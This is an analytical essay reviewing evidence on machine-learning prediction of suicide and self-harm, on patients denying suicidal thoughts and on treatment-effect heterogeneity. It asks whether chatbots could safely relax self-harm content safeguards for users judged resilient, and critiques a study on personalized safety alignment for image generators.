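Seyedsalehi and Fazel dispute NICE's advice in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, arguing that NICE drew strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence. A much larger review has appeared since.

### Machine learning on 35 million records

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, 30 of them from the United States, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. It counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded anything self-reported.

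| Outcome and type of study | Area under the curve | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% (35 to 55) | 95% (87 to 98) | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% (35 to 58) | 95% (90 to 97) | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% (66 to 92) | 91% (82 to 96) | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% (29 to 63) | 93% (84 to 97) | 9% |

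The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a person who goes on to have the outcome than to a person who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The positive predictive values assume yearly base rates of 0.7 percent for suicide, 2.1 percent for self-harm and 1.6 percent for the two combined, which the team estimated from the cohort studies.

In a cohort study, researchers start with a population, such as all the patients of a hospital, and check who later had the outcome. Sensitivity was 45 or 46 percent in all the cohort results, so the models missed more than half of the people who went on to self-harm or die by suicide. The 82 percent comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have had the outcome and compare them with people who have not.

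Case-control studies can make a model look better than it is, partly because the comparison may be too easy. A Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, so its model may have learned to recognize emergency patients in general. Researchers also choose what share of participants are cases, and a higher share makes more of the model's flags correct. In the Turkish study, 45 percent of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and 83.5 percent of the people the model flagged were real cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 9 percent of its flags would be correct in a population where 1.5 percent of people have the outcome.

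The cohort studies have weaknesses too. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. They also gave the algorithms some advantages, such as using each study's best model and its longest follow-up, by which time more people have had the outcome. They had to exclude another 48 studies that reported too little information, and nobody knows how those would have changed the results.

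The review reports a negative predictive value of 96 percent for self-harm in cohort studies, which looks like a mistake. This value is the share of people marked low risk who do not self-harm. At a base rate of 2.1 percent, marking everyone as low risk would be right 97.9 percent of the time, and a model that works at all must do better than that. The published sensitivity and specificity imply about 99 percent. The difference matters for loosening safeguards, because a value of 96 percent would mean that people marked low risk were more likely than average to self-harm.

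Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms do no better than the older scales and are too inaccurate to screen for people at risk or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm, treat the risk factors that can change, and offer every patient aftercare that has been shown to work.

The algorithms may still justify offering extra help. In one US study of patients who had visited mental health specialists, the 5 percent with the highest scores accounted for 43 percent of suicide attempts and 48 percent of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation suggested that contacting and following up with flagged patients could be cost-effective if the test had a sensitivity of at least 17 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. For cognitive behavioral therapy, the sensitivity had to be at least 36 percent. The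 pooled cohort results meet both conditions for suicide and for self-harm separately.

Spittal and colleagues reply that most of the people who go on to self-harm would miss out on help that might have benefited them. This is a strong objection to rationing care by score, but a weaker one to using the flag only to add to the help everyone already gets.

### The same flag in different groups

How much a flag means depends on who is being tested. The positive likelihood ratio is the number by which a flag multiplies a person's odds of having the outcome:

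positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. Spittal and colleagues calculated what share of flags would be correct at a ratio of 10 in different populations. For suicide in the general population, with a base rate of 0.01 percent a year, one flag in a thousand would be correct. For self-harm in the general population (base rate 1.5 percent), 13 percent would be correct. For further self-harm among people discharged from hospital after self-harm (base rate 16 percent), 66 percent would be correct.

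The last group shows how informative a person's history can be. Someone who has recently left hospital after self-harm has a 16 percent chance of harming themselves again within a year, based on that history alone. That is higher than the 13 percent chance for a member of the general public whom the algorithm flags.

A model can reach a much higher odds ratio by flagging very few people, but it then misses nearly all of those who will self-harm. In a US study of general hospital patients, the odds of self-harm were 62 times as high among flagged patients as among the others, but the model flagged only 7 percent of those who later self-harmed.

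### Why other reviews look better

Two later reviews were more favorable. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange, 2024) covered 104 studies and concluded that the algorithms predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior well on average. Among the studies that reported each measure, mean sensitivity was 68 percent and mean positive predictive value was 41 percent. *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction* (Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 studies and found accuracies from 70 to 94 percent.

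The models in these reviews do not seem much better at separating people at higher risk from people at lower risk. The mean area under the curve in the review by Somé and colleagues was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.80 that Spittal and colleagues found for self-harm in cohort studies. The higher sensitivity came with a lower mean specificity of 81 percent, as happens when a model uses a lower cutoff and flags more people.

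Much of the difference in positive predictive value comes from the base rate. With a sensitivity of 68 percent and a specificity of 81 percent, about 16 percent of the people tested would need to have the outcome for 41 percent of flags to be correct. If only 1.5 percent had it, about 5 percent of flags would be correct. The calculation is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies.

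Researchers also predicted different outcomes. In 26 of the studies that Somé and colleagues reviewed, the outcome was suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicide and may be easier to predict from some kinds of data. In studies that used administrative data, such as health records, the mean area under the curve was 0.92 for suicidal thoughts, 0.79 for attempts and 0.80 for deaths.

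Nearly 40 percent of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured the predictors and the outcome at the same time. A survey in which people who report depression also report suicidal thoughts doesn't show that depression can predict later suicidal thoughts. But the area under the curve averaged 0.80 in both cross-sectional and longitudinal studies, so including cross-sectional studies probably explains less of the gap than the base rate does.

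The review by Ehtemam and colleagues combines very different tasks. Its highest area under the curve, 0.97, averages two results from a Korean study, one for suicidal thoughts and one for attempts. Its lowest, 0.54, averages 0.57 for men and 0.50 for women, so for women the model was no better than guessing. Another study, of only 159 people, distinguished depressed patients with suicidal thoughts from healthy people. High accuracy could also be misleading. In a study of 372,813 Koreans who had health check-ups, a model was accurate 77 percent of the time, but only about 0.5 percent of the people it flagged died by suicide.

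### A million adults

Suppose that 15,000 out of a million adults will need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year. This is the 1.5 percent that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm in the general population. If the true rate of hospital treatment is lower, the risks below shrink roughly in proportion. A test with a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, slightly more sensitive than the pooled cohort results, would sort them like this:

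| | Treated for self-harm | Not treated | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,500 | 59,100 | 66,600 | 11.3% |
| Cleared | 7,500 | 925,900 | 933,400 | 0.8% |
| Total | 15,000 | 985,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% |

The test is better at identifying people at high risk than at identifying people at low risk. People it flags have about 7.5 times the average risk. Those it doesn't flag still have a little over half the average risk, because they make up 93 percent of the population and account for half of all cases.

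If a chatbot loosened its safeguards for everyone the test cleared, it would loosen them for 7,500 people who will need hospital treatment for self-harm within the year.

The test would need a sensitivity of about 91 percent, with no loss of specificity, for the people it clears to have a tenth of the average risk. The pooled sensitivity across cohorts is about half that.

A system meant to identify safe users could use a lower cutoff, which would flag more people but clear fewer of those who will later self-harm. In a Swedish study of mental health outpatients aged 9 to 18, a model had a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 48 percent. Out of 10,000 such patients, about 60 would self-harm or die by suicide within a year. The model would clear about 4,800 patients, including 10 of those 60. The cleared patients' risk would be about a third of the average, but the model would flag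 more than half of all patients.

A few models did better. In a US study of women receiving hospital care for mental illness, the model classified most of the women as low risk, and those women had about a fifth of the average risk. But this is one of the best cohort results among 53 studies, so it may not hold up elsewhere. In a health service for American Indian patients, those whom another model classified as low risk had nearly 90 percent of the average risk.

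The example covers a year, but a chatbot responding to a request for a story would need a prediction for that day. Spread evenly over the year, 15,000 cases come to about 41 a day. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity for a single day, it would flag about 60,000 people, and about 1 in 3,000 of them would need treatment for self-harm that day. A test that used current information might do better, since suicidal thoughts can change within hours. But none of the 53 studies reported a prediction period shorter than 30 days.

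### People who deny suicidal thoughts

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they are having suicidal thoughts. Spittal and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends this screening for all patients over 12 in behavioral health services. Screening helps only if people at risk are having such thoughts at the time and are willing to admit them.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of people whose records showed whether they had expressed suicidal ideation. About 60 percent of those who later died by suicide had not expressed it when researchers or clinicians assessed them. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was nearly 80 percent.

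These people had not necessarily hidden anything, because the assessment often took place years before the death and many may have become suicidal later. The term "not expressed" also covers more than people who denied being suicidal. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* describes Swedish patients who died by suicide after specialist care for physical illness. Only 24 percent had any suicidal thoughts or behavior noted in the records of that care from their last two years. Many had seen a doctor in the month before they died, but most of these had no recorded assessment of suicide risk.

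Obegi's *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts beforehand. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) adds that they did so in the week or month before death, and that about 30 percent of people who attempted suicide had denied such thoughts in the same period before the attempt.

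Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. Patients who denied suicidal thoughts had very similar diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances to those who admitted them, so the records offered no obvious way to tell which denials to doubt.

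Everyone in Berman's study died, so it can't show how much less likely suicide is after a denial. McHugh and colleagues' pooled sensitivity of 41 percent and specificity of 86 percent give a rough idea. They imply that knowing someone has not expressed suicidal thoughts lowers the estimated odds of later suicide by about 30 percent, or only about 20 percent outside psychiatric settings. A user's statement to a chatbot that they are not suicidal therefore offers some reassurance, but probably not much. An honest answer about how the user feels right now might be more informative than one from years earlier.

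People may be more honest with software than with a clinician. In one study that Obegi reviewed, nearly 60 percent of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Some may have stopped having these thoughts by then, but Obegi believes the way clinicians ask discourages disclosure. Patients fear shame, being accused of seeking attention, and being sent to hospital.

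The rate of concealment also varies widely between countries. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had denied or hidden them from a clinician, in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*. The share who said they had ranged from 7.2 percent in Taiwan to 48.2 percent in the United States. A chatbot that asked users about suicidal thoughts therefore could not assume that a "no" was equally reliable in every country.

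People have little reason to lie to an app that only collects their answers. But if a chatbot refused to write a story for anyone who admitted to suicidal thoughts, the fifteen-year-old would have a reason to deny hers. People who answer honestly in research apps may therefore be less honest when their answers determine what they can access.

### What a chatbot does not have

Most of the models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed used health records, insurance claims or national registers, which can include diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and earlier self-harm. A chatbot normally has this information only if the user mentions it. The novelist might use it for months without mentioning that he was in a psychiatric hospital last year.

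A chatbot has the user's own words, which may reveal distress that no clinician has recorded, and some deployed chatbots already look for such signs. But Ehtemam and colleagues excluded models that analyzed text, and Somé and colleagues excluded studies that scanned social media. Several models in the 2025 review used text, but it came from medical records. The reviews therefore provide no good estimate of how accurately a chatbot could predict self-harm from a conversation. The screenshot study by Jacobucci and colleagues is closer to this task, and its models did no better than chance at detecting suicidal thoughts in people whose data had not been used to train them.

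Hospitals can also check predictions against later admissions and deaths. A chatbot company would need similar information to find out how many of the users it judged resilient went on to self-harm. Its chat logs don't show whether someone stopped using the chatbot because they were in hospital or because they had finished the novel they were writing.

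## Does knowing who is at risk reveal who is harmed by exposure?

Even an accurate prediction of who will self-harm would not tell a chatbot whom a story would harm. For people with a given set of traits x, such as their age, diagnoses and recent mood, the effect of exposure is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of exposure = P(self-harm if exposed, x) − P(self-harm if not exposed, x)

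A risk score estimates only one probability. Depending on whose records are in the training data, this may be the risk with exposure or the risk without it. Usually it is the risk under whatever mix of content those people saw.

Suppose that a year of reading certain stories had these effects on former psychiatric patients and on students with no psychiatric history:

| | Self-harm without the stories | Self-harm with the stories | Effect | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
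|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former patients | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 10 |
| Students | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 20 |

A risk score estimating either probability would rank the patients higher, but the stories would harm twice as many students as patients. A system that loosened safeguards for people with low scores would loosen them for the students.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) draws the same distinction between two rules for deciding whom to treat. The first selects people whose predicted outcome without treatment passes a threshold, and the second selects people for whom the predicted effect of treatment passes a threshold. The second rule is the right one if the aim is to improve outcomes.

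The two rankings can still match. If the stories multiplied everyone's risk by 1.13, the patients' risk would rise by 1.3 percentage points and the students' by 0.13, so a risk score would rank the people most affected highest. Risk can therefore stand in for susceptibility only if, in practice, the people at higher risk are also the ones more affected by exposure.

### When a risk score is good enough

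In *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024) studied resilience in 2,542 US soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. They defined highly resilient soldiers as those who would stay healthy under either low or high combat stress, less resilient soldiers as those who would develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only under high stress, and "high risk" soldiers as those who would develop PTSD under either.

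Using information from before deployment, the researchers predicted how much high combat stress would raise each soldier's chance of PTSD. High stress had almost no effect in the quarter of soldiers with the lowest predictions, but it had a large effect in the quarter with the highest. Ranking soldiers by their risk of PTSD under high stress worked about as well as ranking them by the predicted effect. On a measure of how well a ranking puts the most affected people first, the risk ranking scored 0.065, the predicted-effect ranking scored 0.063, and a ranking by the sum of recent symptoms scored 0.068.

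The study of soldiers is the best case for using a risk score, but that case depends on how much of the risk comes from the exposure. PTSD developed in 9.6 percent of soldiers with high combat stress and 2.3 percent of those with low stress, so most of the risk under high stress probably came from the combat itself. If self-harm content raised risk by 13 percent, only about an eighth of an exposed person's risk would come from the content. A score could then look accurate by predicting the rest, without identifying who is susceptible to the content. The soldiers also reported their combat stress after coming home, in the same surveys that asked about PTSD, so those who were unwell may have remembered more of it.

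Risk also works as a substitute for effect in an advertising example. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes a model that predicted who would respond without seeing an ad. The model was useful for choosing whom to show the ad because the features that predicted a response also predicted the ad's effect.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York. Text and email reminders raised the share who renewed their financial aid applications on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018. As a way to allocate a limited number of reminders, starting with the students least likely to file did very poorly, because those students responded least. The best plan started with students who had an intermediate chance of filing.

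Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five randomized trials to compare choosing people by their risk with choosing them by how much they would benefit. The trials tested grants for poor families in India, job training, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain and the benefit varied widely among people at the same risk. In simulations that assumed each person's benefit was known accurately, choosing by benefit always did better than choosing by risk. When benefit was predicted from the trials' actual data, choosing by benefit did clearly better only in the class-size trial.

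None of these studies concerned self-harm content, so they can't show which pattern it follows. The recovery-story trials suggest that people with more suicidal thoughts benefit more from the stories, which would link risk to the effect of hopeful content. The main evidence on harmful content still comes from 11 people who watched one film in Vienna.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a fifteen-year-old reads a story about self-harm and doesn't harm herself that week. The story might have kept her from doing it, or it might have made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to observe her during the same week both with and without the story, which is impossible. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* calls an individual's treatment effect "fundamentally non-identifiable" for this reason. Researchers can estimate only the average effect among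 people who share her measured traits.

Even a perfect trial that measures the average effect of exposure can't always establish how many people were harmed. When self-harm among the former patients rises from 10 to 11 percent, the stories may have harmed 1 percent of them and helped nobody. The figures would be the same if the stories had caused self-harm in 11 percent and prevented it in the 10 percent who would otherwise have harmed themselves. For the students, whose rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, the share harmed must be between 2 and 3 percent. A small average effect can therefore hide much more harm and benefit in groups where self-harm is common.

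Sverdrup and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that no soldier would develop PTSD under low stress but stay healthy under high stress. This seems reasonable for combat, but it would be a poor assumption for stories about self-harm, since some people say such stories have kept them from harming themselves.

The simplest way to get closer to the individual is subgroup analysis, which the film and recovery-story experiments used, but it can miss effects that depend on several traits at once. A causal forest, the method used on the soldiers, searches for such combinations automatically:

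1. The program estimates each person's expected outcome and chance of exposure from their traits, and subtracts both from what actually happened.
2. It looks for the trait and cutoff, such as age 25, that split people into two groups with the most different effects.
3. It splits each group again in the same way, and repeats the process on many random samples of the data.
4. It combines the results into a predicted effect for any set of traits, which researchers then check on people whose data the program has not used.

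The final check matters because predictions for individuals are very noisy. A search for differences in effect between people can also find almost nothing. *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening* applied causal forests to a randomized trial that told some people the result of an online depression test. The feedback had no detectable effect on average, and there was little sign that it helped some people more than others. One comparison showed a benefit, but in the group with the second most favorable predictions rather than the most favorable, which looks more like chance than a usable pattern.

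### A rule for hospital admission

Suicide care has one example of what these methods can do with enough data. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that the patients at highest risk are not necessarily those whom existing treatments would help most. In a *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Ross and colleagues examined this for hospital admission. They used records of 196,610 emergency or urgent care visits by US veterans who came with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. Of these visits, 71.5 percent led to admission.

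On average, hospital admission seemed to make no difference to the risk of a suicide attempt over the next 12 months, which was 11.9 percent with admission and 12.0 percent without it. But the model linked admission to a lower risk in 28.1 percent of patients and a higher risk in 24.0 percent. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission reduced the risk by 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on their diagnosis. Most patients who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier had no clear benefit. Two patients who had both attempted suicide in the past week could therefore need different decisions about admission.

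Admission could plausibly harm patients. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports some researchers' view that a hospital stay can be coercive or traumatic, carry stigma and cut patients off from people who support them. But Sverdrup and colleagues note that admission depends on how ill the patient seems and whether a bed is free, and that the severity of the illness also affects later attempts. The veterans' records may have missed something that the doctors saw. HMP Global Learning Network lists this possible confounding and the restriction to veterans among the limitations.

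The researchers estimated that following the model's recommendations could reduce suicide attempts by 16 percent and admissions by 13 percent. *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention* (Interian, Kimbrel and colleagues, 2025) says that prospective trials still need to test estimates like these. It adds that most suicide prevention trials are too small to produce stable models, and that researchers rarely test a model in a new setting.

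Even with these doubts, the admission rule was based on much better data than any rule for stories could have today. Hospitals record whom they admit, the health service records later attempts, and about 12 percent of patients made one within a year. None of the studies of self-harm content had comparable records of what people read and what happened to them afterwards.

### Following one person for weeks

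Repeated phone surveys, like those that track suicidal thoughts, can also compare how a person feels after exposure with how they feel at other times. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study everyday social media use, not self-harm content. Six times a day for a week, 63 Dutch adolescents reported how happy they felt and whether they had used social media in the past hour. On average, happiness was unrelated to looking at posts and messages without responding, but the paper reported that 46 percent of the adolescents felt better after doing so, 10 percent felt worse and 44 percent felt no different.

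If these percentages were reliable, they would support the idea that the same kind of exposure can help some people and harm others. Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* and disputed the method behind the percentages. Beyens and colleagues had categorized each adolescent by a single best estimate, ignoring its uncertainty. When Vuorre and colleagues accounted for that uncertainty, they could confidently say for only one of the 63 adolescents that the association was large enough to matter. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they do not show that there was no effect.

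They also estimated how common each response would be in the wider population:

| Response to passive use | Beyens and colleagues | Reanalysis, population estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 10% | 23% (8 to 39) |
| Little or no difference | 44% | 24% (17 to 37) |
| Better | 46% | 53% (36 to 69) |

The reanalysis found more variation because the statistical model pulls each adolescent's estimate toward the average, which makes extreme responses look rarer than they are. Adolescents may therefore differ even more than the original study reported, but nobody can tell which adolescents respond in which way, and personalizing safeguards would require that information.

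Vuorre and colleagues also object to the word "effect". An adolescent may be happier after looking at messages because friends tend to write when something good is happening. They recommend testing whether specific traits and circumstances explain the variation. In *How should we investigate variation*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues also argue that describing the variation around an average is less informative than it could be.

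A longer study from the Amsterdam group, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found very different percentages. It collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days and reported that time on social media had a negative effect on well-being in 64.3 percent of the adolescents and a positive effect in 11.3 percent. It counted any standardized association beyond 0.05 as an effect. Each adolescent completed about 92 diaries on average, so an association estimated from one adolescent's diaries alone would have a standard error of roughly 0.10, twice the cutoff. The model reduces this error by using data from the other adolescents, but many of the classifications must still be uncertain.

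The percentages may also have changed because the platforms changed. TikTok use was negatively associated with well-being in more than two-thirds of its users, while Snapchat use was positively associated with it in 41.4 percent. Age and clarity of self-image did not distinguish adolescents with different patterns of effects, and the evidence on gender was weak. Platform was more informative than any trait the researchers tested, which is a reason to examine content before trying to classify users.

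It is also unclear whether a person's response lasts. *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) followed 297 adolescents through two three-week studies about six months apart. The effects estimated for each adolescent in the two studies correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. Some of this instability comes from measurement error, since noisy estimates of the same effect will differ. The second study also took place just after the first COVID-19 lockdown, which may have lowered the correlation. But if the correlation is even roughly right, a label such as "not susceptible" would be of little use six months later.

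This method would be very difficult to apply to self-harm itself. People can rate their happiness six times a day, but most never self-harm, and those who do may go months between episodes. Researchers could measure urges or suicidal thoughts instead, but they would not know how closely these track later self-harm. The effects of exposure may also last, so a day without a story is a flawed comparison if the person read one the day before.

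### How many people a trial would need

A randomized trial could compare self-harm directly. Suppose that 1.5 percent of people need hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, and that exposure raises this by 13 percent, to 1.695 percent. The 13 percent is borrowed from news of celebrity suicides, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a story. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

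n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ is the risk without exposure and p₁ is the risk with it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The trial would need about 65,000 people per arm, or 130,000 in total.

Finding out whether two kinds of people respond differently takes more. Each half of the sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another adds their errors. To detect a 13-point difference between the percentage rises in two equally large subgroups, a trial needs four times as many people. The table shows how the number changes with the question:

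| What the trial should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| A 13% rise over a year | 65,000 |
| A 13% rise over one month | 790,000 |
| A 13% rise in one half of the sample and none in the other | 260,000 |
| A 13% rise in one tenth of the sample and none in the rest | 720,000 |
| A 13% rise over a year in people recently discharged after self-harm | 5,100 |

The monthly figure assumes that cases are spread evenly over the year, and the subgroup figures assume that both groups start with the same risk. Larger differences between groups are easier to detect. If risk rose by 26 percent in one half of users and did not change in the other, 65,000 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference. But this would still separate users into only two groups, and only if the researchers had chosen the right trait in advance.

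A large chatbot company has enough users for any of these trials, but the ethical obstacle is harder to overcome. In the basic trial, about 975 people in the unexposed arm would need hospital treatment. If the researchers were right about the effect, about 1,100 would need it in the exposed arm, so exposure would have sent roughly 127 more people to hospital. The trial with only 5,100 people per arm looks more practical, but it would deliberately give harmful content to people who had just left hospital after self-harm. The Vienna film researchers turned away the most suicidal volunteers, which made their experiment safer but less informative about the people at highest risk.

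### Designs that remain

Researchers can randomly assign content they expect to help, as the recovery-story trials did. They can also randomly assign restrictions. A company could keep its default version for half its users and give the others a version that leaves out the act of self-harm, so nobody would receive more harmful content than before. If the restricted group then self-harmed less than the default group, the default content had probably been causing some of the self-harm. The trial would still need safeguards, because the restricted version could hurt some users, such as the bereaved father.

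This design tests only content that the default already allows, so it can't show what would happen if the system allowed more for users it classified as resilient. A company that had already decided to relax a rule for adults could introduce the change to them in random order and compare those who got it early with those who got it late. Whether to relax the rule is a separate question, and randomizing the order doesn't make relaxing it safer.

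Observational data are easier to get, particularly when a platform changes its rules at different times in different countries. Sharma and Wilder give some reason for optimism about imperfect data. They simulated strong predictions of who would benefit, then deliberately biased them, and choosing people by predicted benefit still usually did better than choosing by risk. But they controlled the kind of bias they added, and nobody knows how much bias distressed users would add to real data by seeking out self-harm content.

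Interian and colleagues propose alternating between building a model on large sets of health records and testing its predictions in smaller randomized trials. Researchers studying chatbots could use short-term changes in suicidal thoughts to decide which traits to study in a larger trial, and compare only versions of a story that an ethics committee considered acceptable.

A safeguard can also remove the data needed to evaluate it. Sverdrup and colleagues explain that if hospitals admitted every patient of a certain kind, nobody could learn the effect of admission from those patients' records. Similarly, if a chatbot refuses every user it flags as vulnerable, its logs will contain no flagged users who received the story. The company could keep improving its estimate of who is at risk without learning which of those users the story would have harmed.

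## How do researchers make generative models adapt their safeguards to a user profile?

Nobody has data showing which users a story or image about self-harm would hurt. Some researchers therefore train and test personalized safeguards on guesses about what a person would want to see, while others use an AI model's ratings of whether an answer suits the person who asked.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Yu Lei and colleagues, describes an image generator that is stricter for some users than for others. The researchers argue that a single standard restricts an adult artist too much and protects a child too little.

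### A thousand simulated users

Lei and colleagues had no records of real people's limits, so they invented 1,000 users and built a training set called Sage around them:

1. A program gave each user an age, a sex, a religion, and a state of mental and physical health.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read these attributes and guessed which of seven categories the user would ban and which they would allow. The categories were hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda.
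3. The same language model wrote prompts for unsafe images, then rewrote each prompt to remove the unsafe element while keeping the rest of the scene.
4. An image generator turned both prompts into pictures, which made a pair with one unsafe and one safe image.
5. The researchers labeled one picture in each pair as preferred, according to the guess in step 2.

Sage contains 44,100 such pairs. The generator learns what to show users with given attributes only from the language model's guesses. The researchers include self-harm among the seven categories and so treat it as a matter of personal preference, whereas OpenAI blocks self-harm images for everyone.

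### One request, two opposite lessons

The same request can be labeled differently depending on the user's profile. One simulated user is a 35-year-old man with a hearing impairment, whose profile bans only non-consensual content. Another is a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression, whose profile bans self-harm and sexuality. A request for a picture that depicts self-harm would be allowed under his profile but banned under hers.

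| Prompt | Preferred picture for the man | Preferred picture for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for self-harm | The one with self-harm | The one without it |
| Rewritten to leave out self-harm | The one without it | The one without it |

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise from them. For each pair, the researchers add noise to both pictures and measure how well the model in training restores each one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. They then calculate:

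Δ = change in error on the preferred picture − change in error on the other picture

Training lowers Δ. Suppose an adjustment to the model lowers the error on the self-harm picture by 2 units and raises the error on the other picture by 1. Δ is then −2 − 1 = −3 for the man, so training reinforces the adjustment, but 1 − (−2) = 3 for the woman, so training works against it. The model can suit both users only if its input indicates which of them is asking.

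An adapter, a small network attached to the generator, supplies this information. One language model condenses the profile, including the lists of banned and allowed categories, into a sentence or two, and another turns the description into 4,096 numbers. In the original generator, each part of the picture draws on the words of the prompt. The adapter lets each part draw on the profile as well, and adds the two results:

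output = influence of the prompt + influence of the profile

Only the adapter changes during training. It makes the generator about 6 percent slower and needs 16 kilobytes of storage per user, so a company could use this method for millions of people.

### What the pass rate counts

On the image generator SDXL, 68.4 percent of the personalized images passed the researchers' test. The best alternative scored 57.2 percent. It used a language model to rewrite each prompt to suit the user, then gave the new prompt to a generator with ordinary safety training. For simulated users absent from the training data, the figures were 65.2 and 54.4 percent.

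An image passes if it contains nothing from the banned categories and clearly shows any allowed category that the prompt asked for. If the man asks for a picture of self-harm and gets a harmless scene, the image fails. This failure lowers the pass rate as much as showing self-harm to the woman who banned it, although showing it to her seems much worse.

GPT-4.1-mini simulated the preferences, wrote the prompts and decided which images passed. Three human experts also judged 120 test cases, and the model's pass decisions matched their majority 84 percent of the time. In another check, experts confirmed that the unsafe pictures usually showed the intended content and that the rewritten prompts removed it. Lei and colleagues present this second check as validation of the simulated preferences, but the experts judged only pictures and prompts. Nobody asked people with depression whether they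 would ban images of self-harm, or people with hearing impairments whether they would allow them.

The researchers also tested which information the adapter needs, using an older generator:

| Information given to the adapter | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 22.1% |
| Profile alone | 38.4% |
| Banned and allowed categories alone | 51.2% |
| Both | 64.3% |

The explicit categories helped more than the profile, and a real user could supply them in a settings menu. The profile-only version is closest to a company that knows a user's age and diagnosis and has to infer the rest. It failed more than 60 percent of the time, even though it only had to reproduce another model's guesses. The full system also receives new users' lists, so its 65.2 percent for them is not evidence of better inference.

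It is unclear why the profile helps once the system has the lists, since the language model derived them from the profile. Lei and colleagues suggest that the profile indicates how strictly the generator should apply the lists. The profile may also just repeat the same information in another form, which would make the generator more likely to follow it.

### Preference is not harm

The pass rate measures agreement with simulated preferences, and the study doesn't measure harm. In principle, the same method could train a generator to avoid harm if the researchers labeled the safe picture as preferred whenever the unsafe one was likely to raise that user's risk of self-harm. The rest of the procedure could stay the same. But they would need estimates of how exposure affects different people, and the trials that could provide them don't exist.

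Preferences are a poor guide to harm because people sometimes want content that hurts them. In the UK interviews about online self-harm content, two people had gone back to it to punish themselves, and a system that matched their wishes would have given it to them. People can also dislike content that does them no lasting harm. In the Vienna film experiment, viewers who were less suicidal to begin with felt much worse after watching the film that ends in suicide, but they did not become more suicidal.

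Lei and colleagues blur the distinction between not minding content and being able to cope with it when they describe the permissive setting as "relaxing over-cautious constraints for capable users". Nothing in the profile measures what a user can cope with, and the 35-year-old man counts as capable because a language model guessed that he would not mind.

Even the permissive setting, the man's profile, is stricter than the original generator. When the researchers tested the generators on unsafe prompts, an AI classifier flagged 84 percent of the original generator's images, 33 percent of those made with the man's profile and 12 percent of those made with the strictest profile, which was for a five-year-old girl. The strictest profile was much less reliable with unsafe subjects left out of the training set, where the classifier flagged 35 percent of images.

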